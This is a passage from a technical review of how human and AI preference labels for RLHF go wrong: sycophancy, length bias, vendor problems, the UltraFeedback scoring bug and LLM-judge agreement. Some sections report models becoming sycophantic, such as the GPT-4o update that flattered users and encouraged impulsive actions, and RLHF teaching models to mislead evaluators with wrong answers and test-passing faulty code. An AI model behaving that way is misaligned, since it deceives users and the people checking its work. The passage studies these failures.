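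The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the agreeable response did not flatter them. The experiment measures whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, rather than whether they enjoy being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues expected independent judges to be more reliable than the users. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses as an open question. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations hard to collect, because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

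Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current work does not evaluate what people perceive as sycophantic. An annotator might see a sentence as courtesy or as flattery, and a label that records only the preferred response does not show which.

Annotators are also unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement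 learning began.

### Length and layout

A longer answer often contains more useful information, so preferring it is a mistake only when the extra words add nothing. Most studies measure the preference without establishing whether it is a mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judgements. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of only about three words.

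Bansal and colleagues found no gap in people's choices, but they had capped each response at a length of 128, presumably in tokens (words or parts of words), which would be roughly 100 English words.

Averages can also hide strong but opposite tastes. If half the annotators always choose the longer response and half always choose the shorter, the average difference will be zero even though length decides every choice. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. A better test would change the length of a response while keeping its content the same.

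There is less evidence about formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses in which one used Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, and the other was plain prose. They chose the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. One annotator chose it 63% of the time and the other half the time, so the overall result could easily be due to chance. Four of the five LLM annotators tested chose the Markdown version much more often than the people did.

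Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy. A program can count words or bullet points, but it cannot easily determine whether a response agrees with the user because the user is right. Lambert also lists prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much.

### Tasks beyond the annotator

Some annotator errors have little to do with style. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

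Participants earned more money for correct judgements, but before RLHF they still misjudged about 40% of the model's answers about the passages and 30% of its programs. Guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. After RLHF, the error rate rose to between about 50% and 60% for the passages and nearly 50% for the programs. Most of the errors were approvals of wrong answers. Participants accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers about passages and almost half of the wrong programs.

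How participants checked the programs helps explain the results. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Some of the faulty programs written after RLHF passed every test participants tried. These programs were also harder to read, so participants had to rely more on the tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on the part of this result about training. The original code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer at least 86% of the questions, and the reward model received none of the passages. When the critics restored the text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one set-up they tested. They did not repeat the human experiment. The error rates measured before RLHF are therefore still useful evidence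 about hurried readers, but the increase after RLHF may not be typical.

People also struggle with a broader range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people recruited online. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer systems have since overtaken. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, individuals scored 38.3%. These results suggest that general crowdworkers are poorly equipped to judge difficult technical responses, but they don't measure labelling error, because someone who cannot answer a question may still recognise the better of two answers.

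### Feedback from users

Developers also collect feedback from ordinary chatbot users. These users write their own prompts, so unlike the crowdworkers in the misconceptions test, they may be judging a response that flatters them. They also choose when to give feedback, often by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

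The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up may accurately reflect a user's enjoyment of praise, but it is given too early to show whether the advice turned out well.

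The same weakness affected the decision to release the model. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called the release "the wrong call".

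Users liked the model and it scored well on metrics, but OpenAI soon judged it harmful. The evidence about the cause is less clear. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

### Do experts, time or assistance help?

Time and practice probably help annotators judge more accurately. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, and raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time in a later round. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice.

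The raters may also have worked more slowly in later experiments. They produced about 25 ratings per hour in the first round and an average of 13 in the later experiments, so the average time per sentence rose from about 2.4 minutes to 4.6. AI assistance in some of the later experiments could have changed the pace, but the extra time may explain part of the apparent improvement in the raters' skill.

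Experts plausibly make better annotators, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues found far more factual errors than their crowdworkers did, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its users did not report. In both cases, the experts may also have spent longer or been more motivated. Expertise helps most when a question has a right answer. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists still applied different standards to the same responses.

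Paying annotators for accuracy may not improve it much by itself. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Offering a bonus to the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The people who liked AI least were more accurate because they missed fewer of its mistakes.

Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who first checked responses for a list of specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Such a check would help with obvious faults, but an annotator who overlooks a false statement will not mark the response down for it.

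A reference answer should help annotators who lack the knowledge to judge a response alone, because it gives them something to compare it with. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who showed raters search results and quotations from sources. This raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% on the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least certain about. Unlike a set of sources, a reference answer gives the annotator a conclusion, so it can mislead if it is wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written reference texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models, although the crowdworkers' judgements were unreliable.

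The form of AI assistance matters for the same reason. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its sources, raters were right about 85% of the time if the verdict was correct. They did worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When raters saw only the sources, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

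Dividing the work between an AI fact-checker and human raters was more effective than having people check everything. The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. Using its verdicts when it was confident and the raters' majority vote otherwise raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy was 91.3% when the raters had sources, but they worked in a later round than the unassisted raters. By the final round, the same division of work reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. Sources no longer significantly helped raters, and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate.

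Xu and colleagues found a similar limit when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. People improved by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Breaking questions into smaller parts and asking people about the uncertain ones helped more on long documents, raising accuracy by 25 points, but did not improve deception detection.

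An AI assistant can still be worth using even if people sometimes follow its bad advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether legal cases met a set of requirements. Working alone, they were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. When they worked with the assistant, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than it did alone on most requirements. These tasks all had answers that researchers could check, so the results are weak evidence about whether an assistant would help an annotator resist flattery.

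## What goes wrong when a collection is run?

Preference data can be poor even when annotators are careful and questions are clear. A developer may collect judgements on responses from a model it has since replaced, or pay people who use a chatbot to do the work. Using a language model as the annotator avoids some of these problems and adds others. In one widely used public dataset, about 2,000 responses that GPT-4 had criticised harshly had top scores, and developers had already trained a well-known chat model on them when the error was found.

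### From contract to delivery

Companies publish little about how they buy human preference data. According to Lambert, who describes the process from the buyer's side, by 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with its collection methods.

A buyer first needs a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Vendors can manage only a limited number of annotators, so they favour large budgets and famous customers, and a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win the buyer over. The default contract may forbid the buyer to publish the data it has bought. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

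Buyer and vendor then agree on written guidelines, which set priorities and cover borderline cases. Buyers must book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so they cannot always postpone a collection when they realise it would be better to wait.

A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a delivery every week. At the $1 to $10 per label that Lambert gives elsewhere, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. The first weeks are for calibration. The buyer inspects each batch, tells the vendor what to change, and expects to discard more of the early data than the later data. If a team discards two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs 50% more.

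By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new data improve its model. To check this, it needs working training and evaluation software from the start. A team without this software cannot tell the vendor what is wrong until it has spent most of the money. Inexperienced teams may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of responses from a model they do not trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that they never used in a final model.

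### Why preference data go out of date

Lambert recommends collecting preferences on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. Researchers call such data "on-policy". The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means only data from the exact current version of the model.

Suppose the model often invents references in the first weeks of a contract, and annotators mark those responses down. By the last week, the developer has a new version that rarely invents references but pads its answers. The early labels are still correct, but they contain little information about padding, so the reward model's scores for padded answers are mostly guesses.

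Preference labels lose value when they arrive late. If annotators compare responses in March and the developer trains on their labels in June, the model may by then make different mistakes. Public preference datasets have this problem from the start, because their responses come from whatever models their makers had at the time. Example answers that people write for a model to imitate keep their value longer, because the model learns from them directly rather than from a comparison between two of its own responses.

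The evidence for this advice is weaker than the reasoning, and Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Lambert cites research that found such data particularly important for RLHF, and notes that Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. But each stage also gave Meta more data, so Meta's success does not show how much fresh responses contributed.

### What the interface adds to the label

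Few studies measure how small changes to an interface affect the answers, and Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science. The length of the scale is one of the better understood choices. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so its two middle values mix answers from people with a slight preference and people who saw no difference. A developer who treats these values as ties also discards the slight preferences. A five-point scale separates the two groups because people who saw no difference can choose the midpoint.

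The speed of a reply can also affect how people judge it. Lambert observes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly, even though they want answers sooner. If two responses appear at different speeds, the label may partly reflect the wait. A developer can avoid this by showing both responses only once they are complete, but annotators will then not experience the product as its users do.

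When annotators choose a response at every turn of a long conversation, the conversation usually continues from the one they chose, so an early choice determines which prompts come later. Developers can split a five-turn conversation into five training examples, but these share an annotator and much of their text, so they contain less information than examples from five separate conversations. Lambert warns that splitting conversations this way can bias the data.

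Live conversations also require the team to keep a model running while people annotate. For single prompts, the team can generate all the responses in advance. Someone other than the prompt's writer can then judge them, which may help guard against sycophancy.

### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator can also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit the answer it gives. The developer then pays human rates for a language model's label, without knowing which model or prompt produced it.

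The available estimates of language model use by crowdworkers concern written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, said they used language models for open-ended questions. The survey figure is self-reported and probably misses some users, so the two figures do not show that use has stayed level. Use may be lower for preference comparisons, where the answer is a click, but reading two long responses takes time, so annotators still have a reason to use a language model.

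Chatbot use is harder to detect in comparisons than in written work, because a click has no writing style to examine. A written explanation gives reviewers some text to check, but an annotator can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. The annotation software can record pasted text and very fast answers, but it will miss someone who uses a second device and waits before clicking, and it may flag honest people who read quickly.

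Agreement rates can even improve when annotators cheat. Suppose honest annotators agree with one another, and with a popular chatbot, 65% of the time. If a third of the workforce secretly copies that chatbot, one pair of annotators in nine will consist of two copiers, who always match if the chatbot is consistent. The measured agreement rate rises to

$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 100\% + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 65\% \approx 69\%.$$

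A developer who checks only agreement would conclude that the labels had become slightly better. The developer could learn more by including some pairs that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and looking for annotators who repeatedly make the same mistakes. Developers would have to replace these pairs as chatbots improve, and a few shared errors would not prove that anyone had cheated.

### Pay, time pressure and vendor quality

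Low-quality work can raise the cost of usable labels. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to judge uses of the word "they", then discarded the work of 23 of them because of inattention and low quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 in pilot studies and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. Such screening is harder with preference data, because an unusual label may be a sincere opinion.

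Reports from workers suggest that some vendors' terms discourage careful work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and its competitors. Nearly all had helped train language models, for instance by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. The article describes reduced pay for overtime. If such a rule applies to time spent on a single task, an annotator who stops to check a fact earns less per hour than one who guesses. The interviews do not show how common this is or how it affects the labels.

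Pay disputes have also occurred at contractors for the largest AI companies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers went on strike in Dublin at Covalen, which provides Meta with services including AI training. A buyer midway through a six-week contract could lose trained annotators to such a dispute and have to calibrate their replacements.

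Public complaints about the labels themselves are harder to find, and the clearest one is about image labels rather than preference data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* quotes an engineer at Dexterity, a robotics company, who said the labels it bought from Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, "seemed almost AI-generated". Dexterity later switched to another supplier. This is one customer's impression, and it does not show how often buyers of preference data have the same problem.

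### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

Automated collection avoids the problems of vendors and hurried workers, but software still has to record each judgement correctly. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 assessed the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each response separately and gave it an overall score out of 10.

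A team at the AI company Hugging Face turned the overall scores into preference pairs. For each prompt, the team used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). The team used the pairs to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open chat model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

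In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score and read the ones at the top. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that many responses with a score of 10 were poor and that GPT-4's own critiques of them were highly negative. In one case, the prompt asked the model to act as a bank's customer service chatbot, and GPT-4's critique was that the model had produced no output. The staff also noticed that high overall scores seemed to go to the less capable models.

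In the bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, Argilla team member dvsrepo (2023) explained that this pattern arose because responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones, such as 10. The report does not identify the processing step that changed the scores. GPT-4 had recognised the bad responses, so a test of its judgement would not have revealed the fault.

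A colleague estimated the number of affected prompts by running the critique of each prompt's top-scoring response through a program that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, and the colleague thought most of them needed correcting. Argilla later put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000, or 3% of the dataset. Both counts are approximate. The program must have missed some cases, because it classified the complaint about the missing output as positive with 99% confidence.

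This fault was more harmful than random errors in 3% of the overall scores would have been. It moved some of the worst responses to the top, so almost any response the software picked as rejected would have been better. Zephyr was therefore trained to prefer the worse response in nearly all the affected pairs.

Argilla reported the bug, told the Zephyr team, and proposed ignoring the overall score and choosing the response with the highest average across the four separate scores. The Zephyr team ran a further experiment to check this solution. It changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts, but the bug can explain only about 2,000 of those changes. In the rest, GPT-4's scores favoured different responses depending on whether it scored them together on four qualities or gave each one an overall score, though many of the differences may have been small.

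Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, on the new pairs using Zephyr's training recipe. Cui and colleagues had made a similar comparison using reward models, testing how well each predicted human choices in four other datasets.

| Test | Overall score | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model: AlpacaEval win rate | 90.6% (Zephyr) | 91.4% (Notus) |
| Chat model: MT-Bench score | 7.34 (Zephyr) | 7.30 (Notus) |
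| Reward model: average accuracy on four datasets | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Reward model: accuracy on WebGPT, one of the four | 62.0% | 65.2% |

Replacing almost half the chosen responses barely changed the chat model's results, so these benchmarks provide no clear evidence that the fault harmed Zephyr. The reward models differed more, at least on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate qualities are easier to score precisely, and that seeing all four responses together makes GPT-4 more consistent. If they trained on the uncorrected overall scores, the fault could also explain this difference.

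Argilla avoided this problem but missed that UltraFeedback included all the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Zephyr and Notus were therefore both trained on questions that researchers later used to test them. *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, a talk by an Argilla employee (Berenstein, 2024), lists this oversight alongside Zephyr's. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with the three benchmarks in their own chat evaluation, but had not checked thoroughly for overlap with others.

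Researchers still use the Hugging Face pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of methods for noisy preference data, keeps the labels as provided in its main experiments and simulates errors by swapping the two responses in up to 30% of pairs. The condition with no swaps still includes any errors already in the data. The number of these errors depends on the dataset version, so anyone who reuses a public dataset needs to record which version they downloaded.

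### From several scores to one label

Even when the scores are correct, reducing them to one label hides how the developer weighted each quality. One response might get 5 for instruction-following and helpfulness but 3 for truthfulness and honesty, while another gets 3 for instruction-following, 4 for helpfulness and 5 for both truthfulness and honesty. The second has the higher average, 4.25 against 4. If the developer counts instruction-following and helpfulness twice, the first wins by 4.33 to 4. The label records only the winner, so someone who downloads the pairs cannot see that a different weighting would have reversed the result.

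The label also doesn't record the size of the difference. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with the labels in many public preference datasets, and gives near-ties in UltraFeedback as one reason. It also cites the 66% to 71% accuracy of Cui and colleagues' reward models as confirmation that the labels are noisy. This is weaker evidence, because Cui and colleagues measured accuracy against human choices in other datasets, and people often disagree about such choices.

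Safety is not among the four qualities UltraFeedback rates, so a response gets no direct credit for being safe. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random pairs with three automated scorers to test how this affects the labels. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the original choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%. The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

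The conclusion is plausible, but the 45.2% is weak support for it. It amounts to 226 of the 500 pairs, only 24 fewer than an even split. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, so in many pairs both responses are probably harmless. On those pairs, a safety scorer would have little basis for choosing and would match the label about half the time, even if helpfulness and safety never conflicted. The small shortfall below 50% may reflect a real conflict in some pairs, or the scorer may give lower scores to a feature of the chosen responses that is unrelated to safety. Testing only pairs in which one response is clearly more helpful and the other clearly safer would show which quality the labels favour.

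## How closely do labels from language models match human labels?

With clear criteria, recent language models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. The best models also come close to the human agreement rate on open-ended chat, but people often disagree there, so that rate is a low standard. Average agreement is also a poor measure of how models label contested pairs, where they usually pick a winner as readily as they do on easy pairs.

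### From human labels to AI labels

Developers started using LLM annotators mainly because these cost far less than human annotators and can quickly label many responses from the newest model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early attempt to replace human labels about harmlessness with a language model's. The model chose the response that better followed a list of principles written by researchers, while people still supplied the labels about helpfulness. *RLAIF* (2023), by Lee and colleagues at Google, compared a model trained with human feedback (RLHF) to one trained with AI feedback (RLAIF). People preferred each model's summaries to those of the starting model about 70% of the time, and liked the two about equally. AI labels could therefore train an equally popular summariser, but this did not show that they matched human labels on individual pairs.

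*AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models to simulate human annotators, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed well with the human majority, but training on its labels did not reproduce an important problem seen with human labels, where optimising too hard against the reward model eventually made the responses worse. The problem did appear once the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and added random errors to their labels. It was strongest with both changes but seemed to appear with the random errors alone, so simulating human inconsistency may have mattered more than simulating differences of opinion.

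Lambert describes AI feedback as the default, but outsiders cannot tell what mix of human and AI feedback leading developers use in 2026. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the two dominant forms of feedback for answers that a program cannot check. Some published methods combine human and AI feedback. For example, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences as the main training signal and a language model's quality scores as a secondary one.

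### Recent agreement figures

On open-ended prompts, Casu and colleagues scored six recent models and five people against human labels for the same 120 pairs. Their weighted kappa, which gives half credit when only one side calls a tie, ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models and from 0.30 to 0.41 for the people. The best model, DiffusionGemma, was within the human range, but standard errors of about 0.05 make the order of the models uncertain.

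When a model and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time. The published figures imply about 73% agreement between two people. The annotators' kappa of 0.68 would mean 84% agreement in a two-way choice, but Casu and colleagues appear to have calculated it with six categories, one for each model that wrote responses.

Agreement is usually higher when annotators apply a stated criterion. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model checked whether chatbot responses broke specific rules. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts and models graded scientific answers on three dimensions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, classified how chatbots responded when a user disagreed with them.

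| Task | Kappa, model with people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot response (Casu and colleagues) | 0.21–0.32 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Scientific answers: memorisation (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Scientific answers: validity (same study) | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Scientific answers: structure (same study) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
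| Response to disagreement (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The rows don't all use the same version of kappa, so comparing figures within a row is more informative than comparing rows. Both figures in the last row are moderate, which suggests that the categories were hard for both humans and models to apply.

Some comparisons flatter the model by setting its agreement with a human consensus beside the agreement between two individuals. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, the median rating of a panel of models correlated at 0.85 with the median of three people. Two individual people correlated at only 0.77. But combining ratings removes some individual error, so a fair comparison would use two human panels. A standard formula for the reliability of an average predicts a correlation of

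$$\frac{3 \times 0.77}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.91$$

between two panels of three such people. It applies to means rather than medians, so 0.91 is approximate, but the models probably fell slightly short of human panels instead of beating individual people.

Even when a task has known answers, a model's scores can correlate strongly with human scores overall while reflecting finer differences poorly. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested models on whether two database entries described the same thing. The models' scores correlated with the human consensus at 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 among the true matches. Much of the overall correlation came from telling matches from non-matches. The correlation among true matches is lower partly because their scores fall in a narrow range, but it is still useful to a developer who needs to rank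 several good answers.

The prompt can affect agreement with human labels as much as the model does. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, compared a short rubric with the full guideline that human annotators had received. For the toxicity of customer-service replies, the full guideline raised Krippendorff's alpha with the average human rating from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the short rubric, Llama had partly reversed the scale, on which a high score meant low toxicity, and flipping its scores alone raised alpha to 0.391. The full guideline had mixed effects on judgements of bias and personalisation. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and a developer who changes either one needs to measure agreement again.

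### Agreement with a divided majority

Developers often test an LLM annotator against the majority label of three people. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, but on divided pairs the majority depends partly on which three people the developer asked.

Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs and people split 60/40 on each of the others. A model that always follows the larger group will match the majority vote of three people on 82% of all pairs. Another person from the same population will match it on about 76%. A model that gets every easy pair right and chooses at random on the rest will reach 75%, almost the same as the person, even though its labels on half the data are unrelated to what people prefer. A model that gets the easy pairs right but always sides with the 40% minority on the rest will still reach 68%.

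Whether a model's rate of agreement with human labels is good or bad depends on how much people agree with each other. In Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority label 60.5% of the time, which looked respectable mainly because a person agreed with it only 62.7% of the time. Majority labels also treat a three-to-nothing vote and a two-to-one vote alike, so agreement with them doesn't measure whether a model recognises which pairs are contested.

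### What models do when people diverge

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an LLM annotator detects contested pairs by giving it a standard pairwise prompt that allows ties and counting how often it chose a winner.

| How people judged the pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
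| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The model picked a winner less often when people considered the two responses tied, so it could detect some cases where the responses were about equally good. But it picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. The seven-point difference in HelpSteer2 is within the margin of error for samples of this size.

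Naming a winner on a divided pair can be correct, since three of four annotators may prefer the same response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM annotators promote the majority preference, but these figures measure only whether the model named a winner, not whether the majority preferred that response. They do show that a model naming a winner is weak evidence that people agree.

On contested MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the model favoured the complying response 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time. These percentages imply a sample of only about 38 pairs. When both responses refused, the model tended to prefer refusals that offered a solution or encouraged professional help over those that plainly stated an inability to comply.

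Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. They used a reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always scored the complying response higher. On six ambiguous prompts, one model asked for clarification, and its response lost on five.

Some developers design their models to refuse if any reasonable user might object, or to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. An LLM annotator that consistently favours the opposite policy will give such a model lower scores, even if many people would approve of the model's behaviour. The results do not show how often a human majority would have made the same choices as the annotator, so they are better evidence that it has a consistent preference than that it departs from human opinion.

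### Repeatability and accuracy

An LLM annotator can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) asked nine people to score 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two small open models scored each response three times with a common rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
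| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The human raters agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so human disagreement does not explain the models' poor results. Asking the models again would not have helped much, because they made almost the same errors each time. The two models' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human scores, which suggests that the models shared some mistakes.

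The overrating would not matter much for preference pairs, because adding 23 points to every score leaves the order unchanged. The weak correlation is more serious, since it means the models often ranked responses differently from people. Agreement also varied by subject, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678 on factual questions but only 0.076 and 0.130 on reasoning.

These results are weak evidence about how well current models judge, because both of Tiwari's models date from 2024 and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. They do show that a repeatability test cannot replace a comparison with human labels.

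Casu and colleagues also found, among newer models, that a more repeatable model doesn't necessarily agree better with people. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its pairwise verdict only 81% of the time, compared with 91% for LLaDA-2.1-flash, yet its ratings agreed with people at least as well (0.30 against 0.22, a difference within the margin of error). The three most repeatable models gave the same verdict 98% or 99% of the time on maths and science questions and 91% to 97% on open-ended prompts. Their verdicts changed most when the two responses were close in quality. All six models were more repeatable than the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but those people judged different material and could declare a tie.

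### When can a model replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a formal test of whether a developer can justify using a model instead of recruiting another person. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one annotator, $j$, and compares that person and the model with the remaining annotators. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as annotator $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data support

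$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

at the chosen level of statistical significance. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After repeating this for every annotator and correcting for the number of comparisons, they let the model replace people if it beats at least half of them. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts.

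In one case, three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations from a benchmark called MT-Bench. They labelled about 82 items each and agreed with one another 66% of the time. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, matched the majority label on 68% of items but did not outperform any of the experts.

GPT-4o's average $\rho_j^f$ was 0.77, so on average the expert was strictly closer to the other experts than GPT-4o was on 23% of items. If the three experts were alike, GPT-4o would have needed to be strictly closer on about 18% of items to pass with a sample of this size. The data did not rule out a gap larger than the allowance, but this does not prove that GPT-4o was a worse annotator than the experts, and more items might have changed the result.

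On WAX, a dataset in which people name the relationship between two words, GPT-4o passed the test even though it matched the majority only 38% of the time. People chose from 16 possible answers and agreed with one another on 33% of items. A developer who looked only at agreement with the majority would have trusted GPT-4o on MT-Bench and rejected it on WAX, but the test supports the opposite.

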